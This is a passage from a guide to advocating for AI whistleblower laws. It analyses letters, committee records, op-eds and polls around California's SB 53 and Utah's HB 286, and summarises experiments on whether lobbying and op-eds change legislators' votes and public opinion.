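|---|---|---|---|
| Position letter | Staff who write the analysis | Before the committee's deadline, often about a week before the hearing | Puts a group's position on the record |
| "Support if amended" letter | The sponsor and the same staff | By the same deadline, and ideally before the sponsor settles the amendments | Makes full support depend on a specific change |
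| Testimony | Committee members | At the hearing, with a written copy by the deadline | Answers members' questions in public |
| One-page brief | A legislator's aide | Several days before the member has to decide | Gives the aide something to use when the member asks about the bill |
| Private meeting | The legislator or an aide | Before the member takes a public position | Uncovers objections and asks for a vote |

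Newcomers focus most on spoken testimony, which probably deserves less attention. On 20 August 2025, California's Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, had 274 bills to consider in one morning, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). One minute on each would have taken more than four and a half hours. The chair, Buffy Wicks, encouraged people to send written testimony beforehand and said the committee might reprint it.

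A policy committee gives a bill more time, but the bill's main witnesses usually have only a few minutes each. They need one concrete case, such as a contract tester who loses her job for reporting a dangerous result, and they need to be ready for questions that may have little to do with the bill, like the one about quantum computing in Colorado.

A one-page brief can cover what the bill changes, whom it affects, what it costs, who opposes it and how supporters answer them. It should cite section numbers so a legislator's aide can check each claim. Private meetings have no public record, so members can admit doubts there that they would not voice at a hearing. After the meeting, the advocate should send the aide any wording the member asked for, preferably the same day.

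Each committee also has its own subject. When SB 53 reached the Assembly in July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) barely discussed the merits of its whistleblower section, writing that these belonged to the Judiciary Committee. A careful argument about whistleblowers would have had little effect on the privacy committee. Senator Anna Caballero told a hearing that the Appropriations Committee "does not look at policy issues", only at cost, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Even so, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 53 "as amended", according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so legislators can still change a bill's text there.

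### How a letter enters the record

A California bill analysis usually ends with a list of the groups that have written in, sorted by position, and often quotes one or two letters at length. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) listed sixteen supporters of SB 53 for its hearing on 8 April 2025. Under opposition its staff wrote "None received", but earlier in the document they wrote "No timely opposition was received by the Committee", so an opponent may have written after the deadline. Members voting that day had no objection from industry in front of them.

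The table follows the lists through three hearings. It counts Encode once, although the two later lists include it under three names.

| Hearing in 2025 | Support | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Supporters' letter that staff quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, 8 April | 16 | 0 | 0 | A coalition led by the three sponsoring organisations |
| Assembly Privacy, 16 July | 38 | 2 | 4 | The same coalition |
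| Assembly Privacy, 11 September | 54 | 5 | 4 | Anthropic |

By September, 54 organisations supported the bill, but staff quoted only Anthropic's letter. Anthropic was the one supporter that would have to comply with the law. It wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and it listed the whistleblower protections among the bill's benefits. Its letter was stronger evidence against the claim that the bill was unworkable than a letter from another advocacy group would have been. For a campaign that can get one, such a letter is worth more effort than another twenty signatures.

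The record of advocates' positions also goes out of date. On Friday, 5 September, legislators rewrote SB 53 and, among other changes, removed contractors from the whistleblower section. In the analysis for the following Thursday, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The analysis still lists as supporters Oakland Privacy, which criticised the law's narrow coverage, and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. A legislator reading the list could reasonably have thought both were content with the new text.

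Neither Assembly list has anyone under "support if amended". Most organisations can't agree on a conditional letter in six days, so a group that cares about one clause should write the letter in advance in case the clause is removed.

### The August letter on cost

On 7 August 2025, thirteen days before the Appropriations hearing, SB 53's supporters wrote to Wicks in a letter published by Encode (2025). The first three signers represented Secure AI Project, Encode and Economic Security California Action, the bill's sponsors, which had proposed it and were working with Senator Wiener to pass it. The subject line gives the bill's number and the word "SUPPORT", and the first sentence names the version, "as amended on July 17th, 2025". Both practices are worth copying, and naming the version protects signers if the text later changes.

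The coalition asked the committee to support the bill. One paragraph, which contains no figures, makes an argument specifically for this committee. In it, the coalition wrote that CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, would cost nothing unless legislators later funded it, and that other costs would come from incident reports, possible new regulations and enforcement. It added that if enforcement led to a fine, the money would more than cover the cost of the whole bill.

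According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year on eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb this within its budget. Committee staff also noted an unknown and possibly significant cost to the Labor Commissioner for enforcing the whistleblower section and a cost of about $1,000 for every hour a court spent on such cases, neither of which the coalition's letter mentions.

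The claim about fines is also easy to attack. At that point the bill capped the fine for a harmless, unknowing violation at $10,000, for more serious ones at $100,000, and for a first knowing violation that endangered lives at $1 million. Paying for one year of the department's work would therefore take

$2,000,000 ÷ $10,000 = 200 fines of the smallest kind, or $2,000,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 2 of the largest.

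If companies obeyed the law, there would be no fines, but the department would still have to review their reports. A better paragraph would have accepted the $2 million, compared it with the state budget and perhaps suggested a cheaper way to do the work. The coalition may not have had the department's estimate on 7 August, but it could have asked for one or used the estimate for a similar bill.

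The rest of the letter matches, almost word for word, the one that the privacy committee's staff had quoted in July. It goes through four recommendations from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and shows how SB 53 carried out each one. The report was effective evidence because experts convened by Governor Newsom had written it. The letter was still mostly about policy, although the committee receiving it officially considers money.

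The August letter, written after the bill had grown, discusses whistleblowers only in the last of its four paragraphs. The coalition had argued for protecting them much more fully in April, when the bill contained little besides whistleblower protection and CalCompute. It explained then that confidentiality contracts can stop staff from warning the government, that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, and that dangerous conduct at an AI company might break no law. The August letter mentions only "employees", although the bill then protected contractors too, so the committee had no reason to think that the coalition would fight to keep contractors covered.

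The 34 signers include AI safety groups, small technology companies, a laboratory at New York University, the state's labour federation and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Daniel Kokotajlo signed only as a member of the AI Futures Project. The letter omits that he had left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement, the most relevant fact about any signer. The committee passed the bill on 29 August by 11 votes to 1. It dealt with 261 bills that day, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). There is no way to tell whether the letter affected the vote.

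### The September letter on children

By 24 September both chambers had passed SB 53, and StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reported that Newsom had until 12 October to sign it. Another coalition asked him to do so in a letter that Encode (2025) also published. Most of the 23 signers worked on children's welfare or online safety, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. Only six had signed the August letter, and two of the three sponsoring organisations did not sign this one.

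The coalition argued that policymakers had failed to regulate social media early, that young people had suffered for it, and that the same companies were now racing to build advanced AI. SB 53, it said, would let the public see what those companies were doing before it was too late. Many of the signers had spent years working on social media's harms, so they could make this case with authority. The argument also suited a governor, who has to explain his decision to voters and does not need another summary of the bill.

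The analogy is weakest on whistleblowers, and a lobbyist for the other side could easily have challenged it there. The coalition wrote that Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who had worked at Facebook, had come forward "without protections" and could have done so years earlier if rules like these had existed. But Haugen had filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and federal securities law protects people who do that. More importantly, SB 53 would not have protected a warning that an app was harming teenagers' mental health, unless the company had also broken a law, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover that kind of harm.

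The new letter also contains a copying error. Its first page correctly has companies reporting safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but its second page, mostly copied from the August letter, has them reporting to the attorney general, which was out of date after the September amendments. The new letter also still refers to protection for "employees", although by then the bill protected only the narrower group of covered employees. Reusing text saves time, and a small coalition has little choice, but somebody has to check it against the latest version of the bill.

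Newsom signed the bill five days later. Encode had already told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that his office had helped shape the final amendments, so he was probably leaning towards signing. The letter may have been more useful as public evidence that parents' groups would approve.

### What the opponents wrote

The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the same Appropriations Committee on 21 August, one day after the hearing and eight days before the vote. The letter came too late for the staff analysis, which named three other business groups as opponents.

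The alliance objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of risky uses of it, that its rules were too prescriptive, that its definitions of danger were unworkable, that outside audits were premature, and that the duty to report incidents was vague. Like the supporters, it wrote about policy to a committee that deals with cost, and it did not mention the state's expenses. It offered no replacement wording. In its best passage, the alliance pointed out that if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, the company would have to report a "critical safety incident", even if the employee changed nothing. An aide can explain this problem to a legislator in one sentence, and it would take only one amendment to fix.

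None of the five objections concerns whistleblowers, which suggests that a major industry group had other priorities. This is useful to advocates who care mainly about the whistleblower section.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the section, and their objections changed over the summer. In July, according to the privacy committee's staff, they feared that employees would abuse the protections and harm companies' trade secrets or reputations. They also thought that people "involved" in managing risk might include anyone who tested a model. They were more flexible on contractors, suggesting that the bill define a "covered person" to include both employees and contractors. They did not want it to call contractors "employees" because that could cause confusion over who counts as an employee in other disputes.

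By September the bill no longer covered contractors, and the same groups objected to the whole section. They argued that it rewrote "already robust" whistleblower law for a single industry, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test in a field where experts disagree about risk. The objection to the test has some merit, although New York applies a very similar one to every industry. The groups undermined their claim that existing law was robust by explaining that it deliberately covers only illegal acts, which is the gap the supporters wanted to fill.

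The supporters had made a large concession on coverage, but the Chamber's coalition still opposed the section. This is one case, and the coalition may have cared more about its other complaints. Even so, an advocate who receives an offer like "covered person" should ask for it in writing, with a promise to drop the objection if the sponsor accepts.

### Comments on the experts' draft

Advocates can also try to influence the documents that legislators later rely on. In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), the governor's expert group, announced that it would take comments on a draft report and publish a final version by summer 2025. The draft appeared on 18 March 2025, and comments were due about three weeks later. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* describes a form with five questions.

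The draft already recommended protecting whistleblowers, so the comments submitted in April did not prompt that recommendation. Encode (2025) praised the recommendation the day the draft came out, and TCAI's *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report* noted it that week.

Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, writing in their own names, tried to improve the details. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made three requests, each with replacement wording that the experts could paste in:

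1. The report should not imply that whistleblowers deserve protection for reporting a legal danger only if the company has broken its own policies. That rule would encourage companies to have weak policies. The better test is how serious and likely the danger is, as in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act's "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".
2. The report should mention section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, since a new law that only repeated it would be redundant.
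3. The report should recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for acting on what it receives.

This is close to a model briefing. It is three pages long, starts with the most important problem, cites laws that already use the recommended test and supplies the text. The first request still failed. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published on 17 June, did not recommend the test of danger in the federal act that Bullock and Arnold had cited. It did organise its discussion around that act, but anyone writing about whistleblowers in the United States might do that. It also refers to "actions that may clearly pose a risk and violate company policies" but may not break any law, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol.

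On the second request, legislators already had the information. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff opened their summary of existing law with section 1102.5 in the analysis for 8 April, the same date as the comments. On the third, SB 53 already let employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, but did not create the specialised office that Bullock and Arnold wanted.

Wording close to Bullock and Arnold's preferred test later entered SB 53. In July and August, the bill protected an employee who reported that a company's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". After the September amendments, the employee had to report "a specific and substantial danger" to the public that resulted from such a risk. Bullock and Arnold had proposed nearly the same words to protect reports of any serious danger, but the bill made them an extra condition on top of the catastrophic threshold.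 New York and Illinois also use the phrase, and the public record does not show who suggested it for SB 53, so the change cannot be attributed to Bullock and Arnold's comments.

Commenting was probably still worth the effort. The sponsors quoted the report's passage on company policies in their July, August and September letters, and the privacy committee's staff quoted it in both of their analyses. If the experts had accepted the new wording, legislators would have read it repeatedly. Proposing an edit to a report that will be widely quoted can be worth more than sending several letters about the bill, even if the edit is unlikely to be accepted.

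### Experiments on contacting legislators

Advocacy groups tend to contact the legislators they expect to persuade, so a favorable vote after a letter is weak evidence that the letter influenced it. Political scientists have addressed this by randomly choosing which legislators to contact, then comparing their behavior with that of legislators who were not contacted.

In a New Hampshire experiment, supporters of a bill on smoke-free workplaces e-mailed a random selection of legislators. Daniel Bergan found that the e-mails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted (*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009). In Michigan, Bergan and Cole tested phone calls from constituents and estimated that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the relevant bill (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015).

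Estimates like these are imprecise because legislatures are small. Michigan has 148 legislators. If a researcher divided all of them into equal halves before an evenly split vote, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be

1.96 × √(0.25/74 + 0.25/74) ≈ 0.16, or 16 percentage points either way.

Researchers can reduce this by accounting for party and past votes, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger than a 12-point estimate from one legislature.

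Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) tested the effect of information rather than pressure. Staff inside a state legislature briefed randomly chosen members on pending bills, which made those members more likely to cosponsor them. A later paper, *The Limits of Lobbying* by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reported four lobbying experiments in two state legislatures, with no detectable effect in any of them.

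Several factors might explain the mixed results. Legislators may listen more to constituents, who can vote them out, and to the legislature's own staff, who have a reputation for fairness to protect, than to lobbyists. Legislators also talk to each other, so colleagues nobody contacted may hear the argument anyway, which makes a real effect look smaller. Chance may account for some of the variation. Journals have also historically been more willing to publish positive findings than null ones, which is a reason to give the four null results at least as much weight as the two successful campaigns.

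These results apply only loosely to AI whistleblower bills. It would be hard to recruit constituents to call, because far fewer people have an opinion about who counts as a covered employee than about smoke in their workplace. But legislators are less likely to have settled views on frontier AI, so information may influence them more.

A bigger problem is that the experiments measured support for bills, and support for SB 53 was rarely in doubt. The Senate first passed it 37 to 0, three Assembly committees approved it 12 to 0, 10 to 0 and 11 to 1, and the full Assembly passed it 59 to 7. The decisions that mattered to a contract tester were about the bill's wording, and none of these experiments tested whether a letter can change a definition. Colorado's bill never reached a vote of the full House.

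Constituents' calls are most likely to be worth organising when a vote is close and the bill is easy to explain. For complicated bills, it makes sense for advocates to brief the legislature's own staff, since legislators seem to respond to information from staff.

### Asking for contractors: an example

The invented paragraph below borrows the Chamber of Commerce's idea. It is for a letter about a bill that copies SB 53's definition of a covered employee.

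> We support House Bill 100 if the committee amends it to protect contractors who test AI models. Section 2 protects only employees. Developers also hire outside specialists to look for dangerous behaviour, and a company could end a specialist's contract because she reported a danger to the attorney general. We ask the committee to replace "covered employee" with "covered person" throughout, and to add these definitions: "'Covered person' means an individual who assesses, manages or addresses the risk of critical safety incidents for a frontier developer, whether as an employee, as an independent contractor or as a worker supplied by another business. This definition does not make any individual an employee of the frontier developer for any other purpose. 'Retaliate' includes ending, suspending or refusing to renew a contract because of a protected report."

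The first sentence states the position and the condition, so staff can file the letter correctly even if they read no further. The example explains the problem without making a technical claim about AI that an opponent could dispute. The second sentence of the definition addresses the Chamber's concern about who counts as an employee. The definition of retaliation is easy to forget, but it matters because a ban on firing does little for contractors, whom a company can punish by not renewing their contracts. The final sentence states what the sponsor will gain by making the change.

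A drafter should still check how the new term fits the rest of the bill. For instance, a duty to post a workplace notice may not reach a contractor who works from home. The paragraph also leaves open what the group will do if the committee refuses. A group that considers contractor coverage essential should tell the sponsor privately that it would withdraw its support in that case, but only if it really would.

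### Common faults

Both sides in California made mistakes that a second reader could have caught in an hour.

- Attacking an old version of the bill. The analysis for 16 July quotes a letter from Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, that criticises SB 53 for covering companies by a $100 million computing cost. Legislators had already replaced that threshold with one based on the number of computing operations.
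- Making a legal claim that the other side can refute. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition wrote in September that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety. That act protects reports of fraud. A legislator who learns this may start to doubt the coalition's stronger points.
- Asking for a "stronger" or "clearer" provision without supplying the words. Staff then have to guess what would satisfy the group, and under time pressure they may not try.
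- Making a prediction when a fact would do. "This model could kill thousands" invites a hostile witness to produce an expert who disagrees. "This company's contract forbids its testers to contact the attorney general" does not, if the advocate has the contract.
- Signing under several names. Encode's three entries in the list of supporters probably reflect nothing worse than untidy records, but an opponent could use them to suggest that the coalition was padding its numbers.
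- Sending the letter only to the chair. The supporters copied their August letter to the vice chair and all the committee's members, which cost them nothing. It would also have been worth calling the staff member who was writing the analysis, since the privacy committee, for one, prints that person's name and a telephone number at the end of each analysis.

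## Op-eds, polls and press coverage

An op-ed, an opinion article by someone outside a newspaper's staff, is harder for a legislator to ignore than a private letter, because voters in the district may have read it. It can also help a member who likes a bill but fears a fight over it, because she can point to a respected ally who has already defended it. If an opponent attacks the bill in public, supporters need to answer in public, since a letter to the committee will not reach the people who heard the attack.

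Publicity can also do harm. Once the press treats a vote as a test of loyalty to a party or a president, legislators may vote on loyalty rather than on the bill's merits. An official who was negotiating quietly may stop when a coalition criticises him by name. Utah's HB 286 ran into most of these problems in under seven weeks.

### The campaign for HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked for Google, released HB 286 on 19 January 2026, the day before the session opened. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, the bill largely mirrored California's SB 53 but also required companies with popular chatbots to publish and follow plans for protecting minors.

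Fiefia presented the bill mainly as a child-safety measure. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) traced it to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. This framing was also legally attractive because President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Whistleblowers got less attention. Fiefia told the committee that the bill did four "simple things", and Deseret News (2026) lists whistleblower protection last.

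Two AI safety groups, Secure AI Project and Encode, commissioned a poll of Utah voters from the firm Public Opinion Strategies. According to the press release that Utah Policy carried, "a staggering 90% of Utah voters support the bill". On 22 January, Deseret News (2026) reported the poll alongside doubts from Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, the legislature's leading voice on AI. Cullimore said the bill could conflict with the executive order. He also feared it would influence how companies build models, whereas Utah had preferred to regulate only the models' effects.

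National groups that had worked with Fiefia put him in touch with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who was in Utah for the Sundance Film Festival. Gordon-Levitt spoke to the House committee for about four minutes on 27 January, and several legislators took pictures with him. The committee voted 8 to 0 in favour of the bill, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

When the bill came up on the House floor on 5 February, the House "circled" it, Utah's term for putting a bill on hold. The majority leader, Casey Snider, made the motion, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The House never voted on the bill.

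### The memo and the late op-eds

In the one-sentence memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, dated 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", without giving a reason or suggesting a change. Axios reported in *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* that the memo went to Cullimore.

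Utah Public Radio places the memo "just days" before Snider's motion, but the dated history on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy shows that the House had circled the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo. A source told Axios that White House officials had urged Fiefia over the previous two weeks to drop the bill, and had said that nothing he could do would satisfy them. That private pressure may have begun before the House circled the bill. The memo probably did more to keep the bill from coming back than to halt it.

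House Speaker Mike Schultz said the following week that he understood the administration's concerns and that the House would keep studying the bill (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). The best-known op-eds for the bill came later. On 25 February, Deseret News published one that the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, lists as *The White House is wrong* (2026). The next day, an advocacy group put up digital billboards in Salt Lake City telling David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, to stay away from the bill. They cost "a few thousand dollars", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). On 4 March, Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the bill in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*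 (2026).

| Date | Public argument | Days left in the session | Status of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | News report of the 90% poll | 43 | Waiting for a hearing |
| 27 January | Gordon-Levitt's testimony | 38 | In committee |
| 12 February | Deseret News op-ed against the bill | 22 | On hold for 7 days |
| 25 February | Deseret News op-ed for the bill | 9 | On hold for 20 days |
| 26 February | Billboards | 8 | On hold for 21 days |
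| 4 March | Washington Examiner op-ed for the bill | 2 | Back in the Rules Committee |

By 25 February an op-ed was unlikely to save the bill. The Speaker had taken a public position, the Senate had not yet considered the bill, and reviving it would have required a group of House Republicans to press their own leaders to defy the White House. The best opportunity was probably the two weeks between Cullimore's interview and the motion to circle. His objections were specific, and a Utah company founder or a conservative lawyer could have answered them in the local press before the leadership committed itself. Even that might have failed if the White House was already calling legislators.

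The late op-eds may have had more value outside Utah. In the first week of March, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump to protest pressure on Utah and other states, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Fiefia said in KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* that he would refine his approach before the next session, so the op-eds could still help with the next bill.

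### The case against a state law

The memo gave no reasons, but the administration and its allies had given several elsewhere. Sacks mainly argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow innovation, especially at small startups. The White House also sees AI as a race with China that the United States could lose by regulating too much. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them. Schultz thought states should not tell the federal government what to do about national security.

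May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told the committee that the definitions were too vague. Her colleague Kevin Frazier argued that Fiefia's proposals, which included a separate chatbot bill, blamed AI for deeper mental health problems and might violate the First Amendment. State Senator Daniel McCay told the Associated Press that HB 286 would have driven Utah "out of the AI innovation business". *Trump Wants To Stop States From Regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026) reports that McCay also pointed out that the bill went beyond child safety and protected whistleblowers.

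The argument about startups does not apply to the bill's main duties, which covered only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The patchwork argument is stronger. Model Republic answers that HB 286 closely followed SB 53 and allowed federal incident-reporting rules to replace the state's. But the bill also added child protection plans and broader whistleblower protections, and if every state copies a law and adds something, companies end up with 50 versions. These differences matter less for whistleblower protection than for safety reports. A company can comply with many different bans on retaliation by not retaliating, although it would still have to keep track of different notices and reporting channels.

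Supporters also overstated the White House's promise about child safety. The 25 February op-ed accused the White House of breaking its word to states that wanted to protect children. The law firm Mintz notes in its *White House AI Policy Update* that the order does not exempt every state law with a child-safety rationale. HB 286 also covered catastrophic risks unrelated to children, so the administration could oppose it without contradicting the text of the order, though it never gave this as its reason.

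### One op-ed for the bill and one against

Haskins was a good choice of author for a Republican audience because, as a vice president at Heartland, he could criticise the White House without sounding like a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's readers are mostly conservatives interested in national politics, so he was better placed to reach the administration than to reach voters in Snider's or Schultz's district.

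He opens by writing that Utah Republicans "are advancing" the bill, but the House had put it on hold four weeks earlier. He then lists what the bill does not do, which is an efficient way to reassure readers who distrust regulation. One item, that the bill gives trial lawyers no private right of action, is wrong as written because the bill's whistleblower section let workers sue over retaliation. An opponent could have made an issue of it, and writing "no private lawsuits except by workers punished for reporting" would have prevented that.

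In the last line, Haskins asks the White House to let Utah legislators proceed, but the administration had already told Fiefia that no change would satisfy it. Haskins asks nothing of the Speaker, who could have brought the bill back. Haskins also suggests clearer definitions or different penalties, which is a reasonable reply to the claim that the bill was "unfixable".

He answers only half of the strongest objection. He argues that regulating products and protecting children are traditional state powers, and that Congress has not acted and may never do so, but he does not discuss the cost of 50 sets of rules. He even points out that multinational companies often follow the strictest rules everywhere, which is what opponents fear a single state could cause. The best reply would have been that the bill resembled a law that large developers already had to follow, but that law was California's,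 and praising it in a conservative newspaper would likely have put off readers.

On the day of the memo, Deseret News (2026) published an op-ed against the bill whose criticism is more to the point in several respects. The op-ed opens with Gordon-Levitt's visit and the line that "Hollywood values are not Utah values". It mainly argues that companies would have to publish hypothetical risks to children, critics would then use those reports against them, and companies might slow useful work to avoid the publicity. This is a real drawback of disclosure that supporters rarely discuss.

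The op-ed lists benefits of AI, such as helping children with dyslexia to read, but does not show that any of them depends on the frontier models the bill covered. It also ignores that most AI companies had already promised to write safety plans. But its request is much easier to grant than Haskins's, because it asks legislators to take more time, which they can do by doing nothing. Schultz's promise to keep studying the bill was close to what the op-ed asked for, although he cited the administration's concerns and may never have read the op-ed.

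Neither op-ed discusses whistleblowers in depth. Haskins mentions them in one clause, and the 12 February and 25 February articles in Deseret News do not mention them. A campaign focused mainly on whistleblowers would need to place its own article, perhaps by a former lab employee who could describe what a confidentiality agreement forbids.

### What experiments on op-eds found

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, ran two experiments on whether op-eds change minds. They recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks, and 2,181 "elites", including journalists, academics and legislative staff, by e-mail. They randomly assigned people to read one real op-ed or none, then asked everyone the same policy questions. The five op-eds all took libertarian positions, on rail funding, climate change, a flat tax,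 veterans' health care and Wall Street. The elite experiment left out the one on climate change.

On a seven-point scale, the op-eds moved general readers 0.43 to 0.92 points towards the author's view. Among elites, three op-eds had effects of 0.41 to 0.79 points and the one on veterans had almost none. If half of the people who read no op-ed agreed with the author, about 70% of general readers and about 62% of elites would agree after reading one. Roughly half of the effect had faded after ten days, but the rest was still present among general readers after thirty. Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved in the same direction.

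*Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects some sample sizes and the average effects, which were 0.52 standard deviations for general readers and 0.28 for elites, but does not change the conclusions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employed two of the three authors and paid the participants, on terms that let the researchers publish whatever they found.

These are large effects for a few minutes of reading, but the researchers put the article in front of people who might otherwise have skipped it. Coppock and colleagues treat their estimates as a possible upper bound. They calculate that even a very successful national op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults, so if it changed the minds of 10% of them, national opinion would move by

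0.002 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points.

A local article can have more effect in a small district. Suppose 1,000 of a district's 20,000 voters read it and 100 of them change their minds. Opinion shifts by half a percentage point, too little for a poll to detect, but if five of those 100 call their representative, the office will notice.

Changing a legislator's vote is different from changing a reader's opinion, because a legislator who defies party leaders may lose a committee seat or their help with other bills. The elite experiment does not show how large that difference is. Its invitations went to 32,498 people, including some who worked in state legislatures, but only about 7% took part, and they answered an anonymous survey instead of casting a recorded vote.

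In Utah, the committee supported HB 286 unanimously but the bill lacked floor time, so opinion does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Fiefia's separate chatbot bill, which had no White House memo against it, passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL.

Public argument can influence legislators by making them fear the voters. In June 2026, Fiefia challenged McCay for his Senate seat in the Republican primary, with AI regulation at the centre of his campaign, and led by about 69% to 31% in the count that the Daily Herald reported. HB 286 may not explain that lead. McCay said in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) that voters were angry about prices, and other incumbents lost that night too. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) describes data centres as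 a factor in one of those losses. Still, the result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and win his primary comfortably, which is useful to tell a nervous legislator in another state.

### Judging a commissioned poll

Advocates often pay for polls because legislators want to know what voters think and few newspapers run polls on AI bills. A poll isn't wrong just because an advocate paid for it. These tests help readers decide how much to rely on a result, and a careful opponent will apply them anyway.

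- **What exactly did people hear?** The 90% in the Utah press release refers to a rule that AI companies must adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Few people would say no to that. The release summarised this as support for "the bill", and the billboards turned it into 90% of "Utahns" supporting "AI transparency and child safety legislation". A group should publish the full questionnaire and quote the question.
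- **Who paid, and does the group say so?** Deseret News named the sponsors of the poll. The release called it "a recent statewide survey" and quoted both groups without saying that they had paid for it.
- **How many people answered, and who were they?** Neither the release nor the Deseret News report gives a sample size. With 500 voters the margin of error would be about four points, too small to threaten a figure of 90%. The wording matters much more.
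- **Did they hear the other side?** For California's SB 1047, a campaign-style memo, *California Likely Voter Survey*, found 77% support. Even if everyone else had been opposed, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. A poll written jointly with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation, found two and a half to one, according to AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The samples may differ, but the jointly written poll is much harder for an opponent to dismiss.
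- **Did it ask people to give anything up?** Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 80% of adults said yes.
- **Did it ask about the disputed point?** HB 286's opponents mainly objected to a state making the rules. Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), with more than 500 Utah respondents, found that 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats in the state supported states' right to regulate AI. That is a good majority, but well below 90%.

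The 25 February op-ed fails the last test because it cites a finding that more than 70% of Utah voters wanted AI companies held liable for serious harm, while HB 286 would mainly have fined companies for breaking rules on safety plans and disclosure. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, is a better model. Most of its policy questions pair each option with the strongest objection to it, and the full wording is published.

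A rival poll can also be accurate and support the other side. The Sutherland Institute (2026), a conservative think tank in Utah, found that voters broadly support AI regulation but put responsibility for children's safety with AI on parents, technology companies and schools ahead of government. The op-ed *Utahns embrace AI, parental responsibility and child safety* in Utah Policy used that survey to argue for caution. Voters can hold all of these views at once, and a legislator who has seen both polls will probably conclude, correctly, that the public has not thought much about HB 286.

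Polls specifically about whistleblowers are rarer. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (July 2026) reported that Massachusetts voters generally supported nine proposed rules, one of which protected AI employees who report safety problems. A question that also mentioned the risk to trade secrets would better test support for that rule.

### When publicity backfires

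Some of the Utah campaign's assets also helped its opponents. Gordon-Levitt attracted reporters and may have pleased the committee, but the op-ed against the bill opened with him. Encode used the poll in a mass-texting campaign urging Utahns to press their representatives. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* then reported that Encode had paid for both the poll and the texts, and that its money had historically come from left-of-centre donors. That story is damaging in a Republican legislature, whatever the merits of the bill. The coalition could have weakened it by naming its funders first and letting Utah parents' groups lead.

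The attacks on Sacks carried a different risk. The 25 February op-ed told Republicans that they had "higher loyalties than to party", which made a vote for HB 286 a public stand against the White House. Some voters admire such stands, but most legislators would rather avoid them. Fiefia was taking the opposite approach. A week before billboards appeared with the message that Sacks should keep out, he told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue".

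The billboards probably did Fiefia little harm, because the White House had reportedly refused to discuss any changes. Such publicity is riskier while talks are still producing amendments. During those talks, a coalition should show the sponsor a draft article before publishing it and ask whether it would embarrass anyone whose vote or signature the bill still needs. The coalition can often make the same argument about the bill's text without naming the official.

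## Negotiating amendments before the final vote

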